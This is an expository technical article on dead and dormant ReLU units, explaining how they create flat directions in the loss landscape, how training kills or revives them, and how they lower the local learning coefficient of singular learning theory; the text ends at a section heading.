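# Dead and dormant neurons as a source of loss-landscape degeneracy

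## Hidden units, flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Dead and dormant neurons are hidden units that never, or hardly ever, activate on the data the network receives. The weights of a unit that contributes nothing to the output can change without affecting what the network computes. This changes the shape of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the network's error for every setting of its weights. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies that shape. Its main quantity for a single trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ), which researchers use to measure effective complexity and, increasingly, to study the network's internal workings. Dead units lower the LLC, and barely active ones can lower its measured value. It is not obvious how to tell a unit that became inactive by accident from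 one that is inactive because the network's computation requires it.

### Live, dead and dormant units

A hidden unit takes a list of numbers x, from the data or from the layer below, multiplies each by an incoming weight, adds a bias b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Outgoing weights q carry the result onward, so the unit adds

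q·ReLU(w·x + b)

to whatever comes next.

A live unit activates on some inputs and affects the output, while a dead unit outputs exactly zero on every input in a stated dataset or distribution. For example, a unit with weight w = 1, bias b = −2 and a single input x between 0 and 1 is dead because w·x + b never rises above −1. An input of 3 would activate it, so a unit that is dead on the training data may be live on other data.

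A dormant unit is one whose average activation, relative to the average of its layer, is at or below some threshold τ. Some dormant units are dead. Others are only rare: a unit that fires on one input in ten thousand has a tiny average, yet it may be the only thing that gets that input right. "Silent" covers both dead and dormant units. (A unit can also fire constantly and contribute nothing, if its outgoing weights are all zero. It is not silent, but it isn't live either.)

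### Flat directions and singular models

Write L(w) for the network's average loss over the whole data distribution, where w now stands for all the weights and biases of the network at once. Let w₀ be the best setting in some small neighbourhood. The loss gap is

K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀),

which is zero at w₀ and never negative nearby. Much of the literature uses K for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. That differs from the loss gap only by a constant, so the geometry is the same.

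A flat direction is a direction in weight space along which the loss does not change, so K stays at zero. The dead unit above has several. Its outgoing weight q multiplies zero, so q can take any value. With the bias fixed, its incoming weight can rise from 1 to any value below 2 before an input near 1 activates the unit. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists this among its examples of degeneracy, noting that a dead ReLU's outgoing weights can take any value and its incoming weights can vary until they reactivate it.

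Live units have flat directions too. Multiplying a live ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged. If two units share the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can grow while the other shrinks. But the rescaling is possible at every setting of the weights, whereas dead units exist only at some settings and for some data, so Hitchcock and Hoogland class rescaling as a global degeneracy and dead ReLUs as a local, data-dependent one. The distinction matters because a degeneracy that is the same everywhere cannot help to tell one solution from another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls the generic symmetries boring and says the theory is interesting because different kinds of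 solution have different kinds of degeneracy.

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures, to second order, how fast the model's predictions change as the parameters move, so the second condition means that no direction has zero curvature. A model that fails either condition is singular. ReLU rescaling alone makes a neural network singular, even if none of its units are dead. Classical results, such as the theorem that the posterior over parameters approaches a normal distribution around the best parameter, assume regularity, so they do not carry over to neural networks.

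### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the LLC as a local version of a coefficient that Watanabe had defined for whole models in 2001. Draw a small ball around w₀ and ask how much of its volume consists of weights with K below a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, that volume V(ε) shrinks as well, according to the law

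V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many nearby settings remain almost as good as the best one even under a strict tolerance. If the ball contains several equally good settings, the most degenerate of them fixes the exponent. Lau and colleagues also give λ a reading in bits: with m = 1, it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when one halves an already small error.

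Sums of squares are the easiest case, and Murfet works through them in the AXRP interview. Suppose a network has ten weights and

K = w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀².

The settings with K < ε form a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to (√ε)¹⁰ = ε⁵, so λ = 5. If only eight of the ten weights appear in the sum, the settings with K < ε form an eight-dimensional ball of radius √ε, multiplied by a two-dimensional patch whose size does not depend on ε. The volume is then proportional to ε⁴, so λ = 4. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of ten billion when K uses all ten weights, but only a hundred million when it uses eight. In general, a sum of D squares gives λ = D/2, and each unused weight lowers λ by one half.

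The coefficients in front of the squares do not affect λ. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, stress that λ does not measure curvature and advise against picturing it as the breadth of a basin. If a unit outputs 1 on one input in ten thousand and is silent on the rest, shifting its outgoing weight by u adds about 0.0001·u² to an average squared error. That term still contributes one half to λ, as it would for a unit that fires often. But at any tolerance above 0.0001, every shift up to u = 1 counts as harmless, so the weight looks free. The exact λ therefore distinguishes a dead unit from a nearly dead one, but a measurement made at a finite tolerance may not.

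So far λ has been half the number of constrained directions, but this does not hold for a single weight u with K = u⁴. Here K < ε means that u lies within ε^(1/4) of zero, an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the volume rule gives λ = 1/4. Counting directions would give 1/2, since the loss rises whichever way u moves and there is no flat direction. The curvature at zero is zero, however, so counting by curvature would treat u as free and give λ = 0. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a quadratic loss K = u² keeps u within 0.0001 of zero, while the quartic loss keeps it within 0.01. Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses the same kind of example against curvature counting, which would assign no effective dimensions to a model whose loss depends on its parameter.

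Flat directions can also cross. A unit without the nonlinearity contributes q·w·x, and if the correct contribution is zero, K is proportional to q²w². Starting from q = w = 0, changing either weight alone leaves K at zero, but changing both increases it. The volume of the region where K < ε shrinks like √ε times log(1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas counting two flat directions would suggest λ = 0. The logarithmic factor comes from the crossing of the two flat directions.

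Watanabe's theorems assume that the loss is an analytic, and therefore very smooth, function of the weights. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so the theorems may not apply to ReLU networks. Lau and colleagues describe the theory's assumptions as sufficient but not necessary for many of its results. In any case, a unit whose pre-activation stays well below zero on every input, like the one with bias −2, does not raise this problem, because small changes to its weights do not change K.

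### Free energy

The link between λ and learning runs through a quantity called the free energy. Let n be the number of training samples and Lₙ the average loss on them. A Bayesian learner starts with a spread of belief over all weight settings and updates it on the data. The free energy Fₙ of a region is minus the logarithm of the total support that the prior and the data together give to the settings inside it, so low free energy means high probability. For a small region around w₀, Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, is

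Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n,

with corrections that grow only like log log n. In a regular model with d parameters λ equals d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion of classical statistics.

A Bayesian learner weighs a region by the total support for all the settings in it, so between two regions with equal loss it favours the one where more settings do nearly as well. A lower λ means more such settings, and the advantage grows with the amount of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the free-energy difference between two solutions of comparable training loss as (λₐ − λᵦ)·log n, to leading order. For the two sums of squares above, with λ = 5 and λ = 4, a learner with ten thousand samples would favour the more degenerate solution (λ = 4) by about ten thousand to one, ignoring constant factors.

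When the losses differ, the learner trades accuracy against degeneracy. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with n samples, the learner favors the simpler but less accurate solution as long as n/log n is smaller than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. If λ differs by 1 and the loss by 0.01, the learner switches to the more accurate solution at roughly 650 samples, where n/log n reaches 100.

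These results are theorems about Bayesian inference. Practical training uses gradient-based methods, and nobody has proved that these methods favor the same solutions. Lau and colleagues say only that they suspect they do.

### Why silent units matter

Researchers care about λ largely because they read it as a sign of a network's internal structure, which matters partly for safety. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations in ways that testing alone may not reveal. A measure that responds to internal structure would help detect such differences.

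There is some evidence that the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, responds to changes in what a network has learned. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000, by sampling weights near the current ones. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the resulting curve. Most stages coincided with a recognisable change. The language model learned which word pairs are common, then learned longer common phrases, then built the circuit that lets it continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied variants of the LLC to single components and followed attention heads as they took on separate roles.

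The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the match between LLC curves and developmental events as the central result of this programme, but notes that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers pair a transition in the curve with a known event after training, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict such an event. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared local geometry with the effects of direct interventions across 154 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model. Changes in a component's overall curvature tracked changes in its causal importance, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, though much of that correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. They also point out that geometry alone is not enough to identify which computation a change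 reflects.

λ measures how precisely a model's weights must be set to implement a solution, which depends on the parametrisation. A low λ therefore does not mean that a network has learned something simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an example that is contrived, as they acknowledge. Their one-weight model blends a simple function with a random lookup table so that the lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the simple function has λ = 1/2.

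Unused weights are a more ordinary reason the LLC can be misread. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the estimated LLC fell by 12.3 in one stage and by 44.1 in the next, while a large share of the weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. They conjecture that the LLC fell partly because the output had become insensitive to many parameters. A dead ReLU also makes the output insensitive to its weights, although the zeroed weights in this model were not a case of dead ReLUs.

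The local learning coefficient λ depends only on K near w₀. Two networks with the same final weights therefore have the same λ, even if one lost a unit to a single oversized training step and the other lost it because a simpler function fitted the data just as well. During training, a fall in λ alone is not enough to tell whether a network has reorganised its computation or merely lost a unit.

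## How training silences a ReLU unit and why it stays silent

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss. A dead unit's weights have no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

### Why the gradients vanish

Take a unit that feeds a single output, and write z = w·x + b for its pre-activation, so that it contributes q·ReLU(z). Let g(x) be the derivative of the loss on input x with respect to the output. (For half the squared error, g is the output minus the target.) The chain rule gives

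∂L/∂q = average of g(x)·ReLU(z),

∂L/∂w = average of g(x)·q·1[z > 0]·x,

∂L/∂b = average of g(x)·q·1[z > 0],

where the averages run over the training inputs and 1[z > 0] equals one when z is positive and zero otherwise. If z is negative on every input, every term in all three averages is zero, however large the errors g(x) are. The same holds for any batch of training examples, so computing gradients on random batches does not help. Further layers above the unit complicate g(x)·q but leave the factor 1[z > 0] in place.

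Training can usually still change a unit that fires but has q = 0. The gradients for w and b are zero, but the gradient for q usually is not, so the next step changes q and the step after that can change w and b.

*Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization* (Jiang, 2019) concludes that gradient descent cannot revive a dead unit. This holds for plain gradient descent when the unit's inputs stay fixed, but in practice a hidden unit's inputs often change, and most optimisers add other terms to the plain gradient.

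### One step too far

A network with a single unit, f(x) = q·ReLU(wx + b), is trained on two examples, x = 0 with target 0 and x = 1 with target 1. It fits both perfectly when w = 1, b = 0 and q = 1. If training starts at w = 1, b = 0.5 and q = 2, the outputs are 1 and 3, so the errors are 1 and 2, and the gradients are 2 for w, 3 for b and 1.75 for q.

| | w | b | q | z at x = 0 | z at x = 1 | Loss |
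|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| After one step of size 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.825 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| After one step of size 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 1.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The larger step pushes the bias so low that neither input can activate the unit. All three gradients are then zero, so the loss stays at 0.25 permanently. On a loss curve this would look like a successful step, since the loss fell by four fifths, to nearly the same value as after the smaller step.

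*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) names large updates, from high learning rates or momentum, as perhaps the most common cause of dead units. With momentum, the optimiser follows a running average of past gradients, which can carry the weights past their target. Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, analysed this for one unit with normally distributed inputs. The unit fires with probability Φ(b/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the length of w. It is never exactly dead, but at b/‖w‖ = −4 it fires on about three inputs in 100,000 and its gradients are close to zero. The values of w and b for which b/‖w‖ is −4 or lower form a cone with its tip at the origin.

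With a step size of 0.1, a momentum coefficient above about 0.7 makes the weights oscillate around the best setting, and they can end up inside the cone. Arnekvist and colleagues also trained networks on four regression datasets and found that shrinking the targets produced more dead units, but only with momentum. This fits the geometry, because smaller targets move the best weights closer to the tip of the cone without shrinking the oscillation.

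Momentum causes a different problem in networks where few units fire on any one input. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, trained networks that keep only the k most active units in a layer. They found that some optimisers, especially Adam and RMSProp, kept updating inactive units from out-of-date averages, which killed many of them. They call this "stale momentum" and avoided it by using gradient descent without momentum.

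### Units that start out dead

Some units are dead before training starts. In the extreme case, a whole layer is dead and the output does not depend on the input. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) bounds the probability of this for a network with k layers of n units each, whose weights and biases are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero.

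For any one input, a random unit is off with probability one half, because flipping the signs of its weights and bias turns "off" into "on". All n units in a layer are off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a single input survives k layers with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. The network is alive if at least one input survives, which makes this a lower bound. For the upper bound, Rister and Rubin note that every layer after the first has only non-negative inputs. A layer is then certainly dead if none of its n² + n weights and biases is positive. Together,

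(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1).

For 100 layers of three units, the lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network is alive are roughly two in a million and 98%. In simulations with up to 15 units per layer and up to 256 layers, the true probability approached the lower bound as networks grew wider and deeper. The lower bound is fairly reassuring for networks of ordinary width, since a 100-layer network with ten units per layer has at least a 91% probability of being alive.

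Single dead units are harder to rule out. In a deep random network, the signals from different inputs become more alike with each layer. If they were identical, each unit in a late layer would be equally likely to be on for every input or off for every input, so about half of those units would start out dead.

As a remedy, Rister and Rubin propose flipping the signs of all the weights and biases in a layer whenever that layer switches off more than half of the inputs that survived the earlier layers. Batch normalisation, which recentres each unit's pre-activations over a batch, also prevents the death of a whole network, but individual units can still die. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) reports that an asymmetric weight distribution called RAAI makes dead layers much rarer without eliminating them.

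In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found that in trained image classifiers, units in layers without skip connections generally fired on fewer than half of the inputs, with those closer to the output firing less often. Their analysis of a single unit suggests that slow, dying units can appear with any weight initialisation.

### Noise that works in one direction

Training usually computes each gradient on a small random batch, which adds noise to every step. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) argue that this noise carries units into the dead region much more easily than out of it. The noise shifts a live unit's weights slightly with each batch, but once the unit is dead, its gradient is zero on every batch, so the noise no longer moves its weights.

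They illustrate the idea with a random walk that starts at a distance w₀ from the border and stops permanently when it reaches it. With learning rate η, the probability that the walk is still going at time t is erf(w₀/√(2ηt)), where erf is the error function. For w₀ = 1, this probability is 68% when ηt = 1 and 8% when ηt = 100, and it approaches zero as t grows. Real networks do not lose all their units, partly because the gradients and their noise shrink as the loss approaches zero. The walk also ignores any drift caused by the task, so it best describes a unit whose activation has little to do with the targets.

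The best evidence for this account comes from a small network, with layers of 100, 300 and 10 units, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues isolated the noise by subtracting the full gradient from the gradient of a single example, then trained on the remainder alone. About as many units died as in ordinary training. Far fewer died when they applied Gaussian noise to all the weights instead, because the noise also reached dead units and revived some of them. When they restricted the Gaussian noise to live units, dead units accumulated quickly again. The last two runs differed only in which units the noise reached, so comparing them tests the proposed mechanism quite directly.

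Inactive units accumulated similarly in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 hidden units if each convolutional filter counts as one. The number of inactive units jumped early in training and then levelled off. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger regularisation all increased this number. Wider networks lost a larger share of their units but still ended up with more active ones. A unit counted as inactive if its activation stayed below 0.01, so the counts may include some dormant units that are not strictly dead.

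With Adam, over 99% of the units that became inactive stayed inactive. With stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, about 75% of the units that became inactive were dead at the end of training. Most revivals happened when the learning rate dropped, but many of the revived units later died again. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect that Adam leaves more of these units dead because it divides each weight's step by an estimate of its recent gradient size. A nearly dead unit has tiny gradients, so the divisor becomes tiny and a few noisy gradients can produce an enormous step.

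The lost units seem to have mattered little, since removing dead units every 1,000 steps, which gave them no chance to revive, barely affected accuracy. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used this effect to compress networks by encouraging units to die and then deleting them. A ResNet-50 trained this way on the ImageNet photo collection lost 62% of its units and classified 71.5% of test images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the full network.

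### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also remove a unit in a way that does not depend on the flat half of the ReLU. If w, b and q are all zero, all the unit's gradients are zero for any activation function that passes through the origin. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call such a set of weights invariant because stochastic gradient descent cannot leave it. They ask when training drifts towards it from nearby.

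Near an invariant set, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from the set, so it multiplies that distance by random factors. Multiplying a weight by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves it at 0.75 of its original size, even though the two factors average to 1. If the average gradient makes a single weight θ grow at rate μ and the noise has relative strength ζ, the logarithm of θ drifts at rate μ − ζ²/2, so θ collapses to zero whenever ζ² exceeds 2μ. Chen and colleagues give the example of the loss (θ² − μ)²/4, where enough noise drives training to the local maximum at zero instead of the minima at ±√μ.

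They then apply the argument to a single unit q·σ(wx) with a smooth activation σ, trained by gradient descent with learning rate η and noise of strength ζ in the labels. Training is drawn towards w = q = 0 if

σ′(0)·η·ζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²,

where the sums run over the training examples and σ′(0) is the slope of the activation at zero. The right-hand side measures how strongly the inputs predict the targets. Whether the unit collapses therefore depends on how useful it could be as well as on the noise, which makes "accident" a slightly awkward word for it.

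Chen and colleagues counted the independent units in two deep image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, after discarding units with very small weights and merging near-duplicates. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, while batch size had a less regular effect. Keeping the learning rate high for longer, even after the loss had stopped falling, also left fewer independent units and gave better test accuracy once the rate was lowered.

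It is not clear how far this carries over to ReLU networks. Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, in these experiments because ReLU's extra symmetries may create larger invariant sets, a possibility they leave for future work. Their most striking examples are also large groups of duplicated units rather than units that vanished. A collapsed unit can sometimes recover, because lowering the learning rate can make the invariant set repel training instead of attracting it, although escape takes longer the closer the unit is to the set. A dead ReLU unit, by contrast, may have large weights, and lowering the learning rate does not directly revive it.

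### Weight decay and the bias

Weight decay shrinks weights by a fixed proportion at every step, whatever the gradient, so it acts on dead units too. Suppose it multiplies both w and b by some c between 0 and 1. The new pre-activation is

c(w·x) + cb = c(w·x + b),

which has the same sign as the old one. On fixed inputs the unit stays dead, however long the decay continues.

The result changes if only w decays, since then

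c(w·x) + b = c(w·x + b) + (1 − c)b.

For a dead unit, the first term is negative. If b is negative or zero, the sum stays negative and the unit stays dead. If b is positive, the pre-activation approaches b as c shrinks, so the unit must eventually fire. With w = −3, b = 1 and inputs between 0.5 and 1, for example, the pre-activation lies between −2 and −0.5. The unit starts firing again once w rises above −2, which takes 41 steps if w shrinks by 1% per step.

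An L1 (Lasso) penalty shrinks parameters by equal amounts rather than equal proportions, so it can revive a dead unit even when it applies to the bias. With w = 3, b = −2 and inputs up to 0.5, the unit is dead. If w and b each move 1.2 closer to zero, the pre-activation at 0.5 rises from −0.5 to 0.1.

Stronger regularisation is still found to leave more dead units, because it also shrinks the pre-activations of live units and so brings them closer to the border. In a batch-normalised network, each pre-activation is a learned scale times a standardised signal, plus a learned offset. The compression method of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues shrinks the scale but not the offset, so each pre-activation approaches its offset, and units with a negative offset die.

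### What can revive a dead unit

Changes in earlier layers can revive a dead unit. A second-layer unit with w = 1 and b = −2 is dead as long as the unit feeding it never exceeds 1. That earlier unit still learns through its other connections, and if its activation grows past 2, the dead unit fires. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) concludes from a toy model that ReLU nodes rarely stay dead throughout training. In that model, a node counts as inactive when it is off for the current example, a much weaker condition than being off for the whole training set, so the conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the 99% that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues report for Adam.

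A shift in the data can also reactivate a silent first-layer unit. Arnekvist and colleagues treat a change in the inputs as the only way a silent unit can become active again, which is true if only the gradient changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, the inputs shift all the time as the agent's behaviour changes.

Momentum keeps a unit's weights moving after its gradients have vanished. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, they travel another nine times the length of the last step. This usually pushes the unit's pre-activations further below zero, because the weights continue in the direction that switched the unit off. But a movement that lowers the pre-activation on one input may raise it on another, and the unit can become active again on that second input.

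Injected noise can revive a dead unit if the noise reaches that unit's weights, as the experiment with handwritten digits showed. A penalty that ties units together can also revive them. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps the incoming weight vectors in a layer roughly at right angles to one another. When the live units' weight vectors move, the penalty also rotates those of the dead units, which may revive some of them but is not guaranteed to. *Synaptic Stripping* instead deletes some of a dead unit's incoming weights.

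Layer normalisation gives a dead unit's incoming weights a gradient. It standardises all the pre-activations in a layer together, so the dead unit's pre-activation affects the other units, and the gradient reaches its weights through them. Batch normalisation standardises each unit separately, so it does not provide this gradient. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) models the effect with random walks. Layer normalisation did not prevent dead units when the steps were like those of plain gradient descent, but it stopped their number from rising steadily when the steps had a fixed size, as in RMSProp or Adam.

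### Dead units and bad local minima

If the weights of dead units cannot change, those units might trap training at a poor solution. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2018) shows when this happens for networks with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. The hinge loss is zero for any example that the network classifies correctly with enough margin. At every local minimum of the loss, each example with a nonzero loss activates no unit that has a nonzero outgoing weight. The hidden layer therefore contributes nothing to the output for that example, and small changes to the weights do not alter that.

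These bad minima depend on dead data points, which are examples that activate no unit. A network can have hundreds of dead units and still be free of these minima, provided that every example activates at least one unit. It can also be stuck with no dead units, if every unit fires on some examples but none fires on those the network gets wrong. The theorem does not extend to three or more classes with the usual hinge loss, where an example can activate units and remain unsolved.

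Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, study stationary points, where no small movement lowers the loss to first order, in networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. An "escape neuron" is a unit whose weights can be changed to lower the loss from such a point. In a network with one output, it has an outgoing weight of zero, and turning its incoming weights in some direction would make its activation line up with the remaining errors. Changing the incoming and outgoing weights together then lowers the loss. They prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum and, for a single output, that one with an escape neuron is not.

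Dead units are never escape neurons, because they stay off when their incoming weights rotate slightly. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained 50 units on five examples from extremely small starting weights. The loss stalled at two saddle points, which training left after about 42,000 and 152,000 steps. Each time, training escaped because live units with tiny weights grew. Once no such units were left, training settled in a local minimum. The dead units' weights never changed, because they pointed in directions that kept the units off for all five examples. In this setup, about 28% of random starting directions do so. A network with many dead units can therefore use only some of its weights to escape a saddle point.

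### Leaky and smooth activations

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. A unit that is negative on every input then still contributes a linear function of the input, and the gradients of its weights are α times what they would be on the positive side. Laurent and von Brecht prove that when the networks above use leaky ReLUs and the two classes are weighted equally, every local minimum is global.

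In practice the difference can be smaller. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that inactive units also accumulated in ResNet-18 with a leaky slope of 0.05 and with Swish, a smooth activation. Their compression method still worked when they deleted leaky units that were negative on every example in a large batch. Rister and Rubin suspect that an input with a very weak gradient is much the same as a dead one, because training averages its gradient with stronger ones from the rest of the batch.

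Smooth activations such as GELU approach zero for large negative inputs without reaching it. At z = −4, GELU outputs about −0.0001 and has a slope of about −0.0005. A unit with pre-activations near this value on every input will hardly change during an ordinary training run, but it is dormant rather than dead, and the loss is not exactly flat along its weights.

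## How much a dead unit lowers the learning coefficient

A unit well inside the dead region adds nothing to the learning coefficient λ, so when a unit dies, λ falls by the amount the unit added while it was live. For a unit with d inputs and m outputs, that amount is normally (d + m)/2. Each death lowers λ by 5.5 in a network with ten inputs and one output, and by 512 in a layer with 512 units below it and 512 above.

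### Counting what each unit adds

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = c + Σᵢ qᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where each wᵢ has d entries and each qᵢ, like the output bias c, has m. The derivation needs some assumptions. The loss is the average squared error, and at w₀ the network computes the target function exactly. The inputs fill a region of space instead of forming a finite list of points. Finally, each live unit has an activation boundary of its own (the surface w·x + b = 0, where the unit switches on), and this boundary passes through the region that the inputs fill.

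When the weights move slightly away from w₀, the output changes by a sum of functions of x, one for each weight, and K is the average square of that change. If r of these functions are linearly independent and the remaining directions are exactly flat, K behaves like a sum of r squares and λ = r/2. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves that when the output error is polynomial in x, K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. Constant multiples do not affect λ, so that sum can replace K when calculating λ.

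A live unit with d inputs and one output computes q·ReLU(z), where z = w·x + b. Its derivative with respect to q is ReLU(z). Where the unit fires, its derivatives with respect to b and each incoming weight wⱼ are q and q·xⱼ, and elsewhere they are zero. Because z is a linear combination of the xⱼ and a constant, ReLU(z) is a linear combination of the other derivatives. This dependence comes from the rescaling symmetry, and it leaves d + 1 independent functions out of d + 2. With m outputs, the unit has d + m + 1 weights and d + m independent functions, so it adds (d + m)/2 to the learning coefficient.

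The contributions of different live units add up because their boundaries differ. Suppose some combination of all these functions were zero on every input. At a point on one unit's boundary, that unit's functions jump or bend while the others stay smooth, so that unit's functions would have to cancel among themselves, which happens only under rescaling.

A unit that fires on every input adds less to λ than one whose boundary crosses the data, because it can only contribute a linear function of x. In a network with one output, the first such unit adds d/2, since the output bias already covers the constant term. Any further unit of this kind adds nothing.

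A recycled unit has fresh incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Reinforcement learning researchers create such units to bring dormant ones back into use. While the outgoing weights are zero, changing w or b does not affect the network's output. Changing one of the m outgoing weights adds a multiple of ReLU(z) to one output. To keep K below ε, the outgoing weights must therefore stay within about √ε of zero, while the incoming weights and bias can take any value in the neighbourhood, so the unit adds m/2 to the learning coefficient. Strictly, this holds only if the network already fits its target. If the recycled unit could reduce the remaining errors, w₀ is not a minimum, and the local learning coefficient is not properly defined there until training settles.

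A dead unit whose pre-activation stays below zero by some margin adds 0. Aoyagi states this as a rule for ReLU networks. If a unit outputs zero on every input, and still does so after small changes to the weights, one can delete its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights before computing λ. In Aoyagi's example the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative and the network computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1).

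The second unit never fires, so its four parameters drop out of the calculation.

The same counting works for a hidden layer in a deeper network, with d and m as the widths of the layers below and above it, provided nothing else in the network is redundant.

### A network with 100 hidden units

The example network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output with a bias. Each hidden unit has ten incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight, so the network has 1,201 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 600.5. Rescaling lowers λ by one half for each hidden unit, to 550.5 when every unit is live. In the table, 60 units stay live and the state of the other 40 varies.

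| State of the other 40 units | Added per unit, in general | Added per unit, here | λ of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | (d + m)/2 | 5.5 | 550.5 |
| Recycled | m/2 | 0.5 | 350.5 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 330.5 |

Recycling the 40 dead units raises λ by 20 without changing the function the network computes. If training then turns them into live units with boundaries of their own, λ rises by another 200. A recycled unit adds about a tenth as much to λ as a live one when the network has one output, and half as much when the layers above and below have equal widths.

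The network with 100 live units and the one with 60 cannot compute the same function, since each live unit bends the output at a different place. A Bayesian learner therefore trades off the gap of 220 between their coefficients against accuracy. By the free energy formula, the 100-unit solution is preferred if it lowers the loss (measured as negative log-likelihood) by more than 220·log n/n. This threshold is about 0.2 per sample at n = 10,000 and 0.003 at n = 1,000,000.

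### The edge of the dead region

A unit can also sit exactly at the point of dying. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and take the unit ReLU(x − 1 + t) with an outgoing weight of 1. At t = 0 it is off everywhere except at x = 1, where its pre-activation is exactly zero. For negative t the unit is dead and K = 0. For a small positive t it fires on inputs between 1 − t and 1, with outputs between 0 and t, and the average squared change is

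K = ½·∫₀ᵗ s² ds = t³/6.

The settings with K < ε run from −r, the edge of the chosen neighbourhood, to (6ε)^(1/3). As ε shrinks, the positive part vanishes but the negative part keeps its length r, so the volume does not go to zero and the unit adds 0 to the learning coefficient. With only the positive side, the exponent would be 1/3.

Aoyagi defines λ as the threshold c below which K^(−c) has a finite integral near w₀, which gives the same answer. On the positive side, the integral of t^(−3c) is finite for c below 1/3. On the flat side, K is zero, so K^(−c) is infinite for every positive c and the threshold is 0.

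The same reasoning holds with more inputs. The dead settings of (w, b) form a convex cone, and a small ball around any point on the cone's surface has a fixed fraction of its volume inside the cone. This includes the point where a ReLU unit's weights and bias are all zero. For example, with one input between −1 and 1, the unit is dead whenever b ≤ −|w|, which is a quarter of all directions in the (w, b) plane, so the unit adds 0 to the learning coefficient.

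The exact λ therefore jumps at the edge. With d = m = 1, the unit adds nothing to λ at t = 0 but adds 1 at t = 0.01, where it fires on one input in 200. K rises slowly from t = 0 and is still below 0.0002 at t = 0.1, so sampling-based estimates can miss the jump.

### Why analyticity fails, and why the count survives

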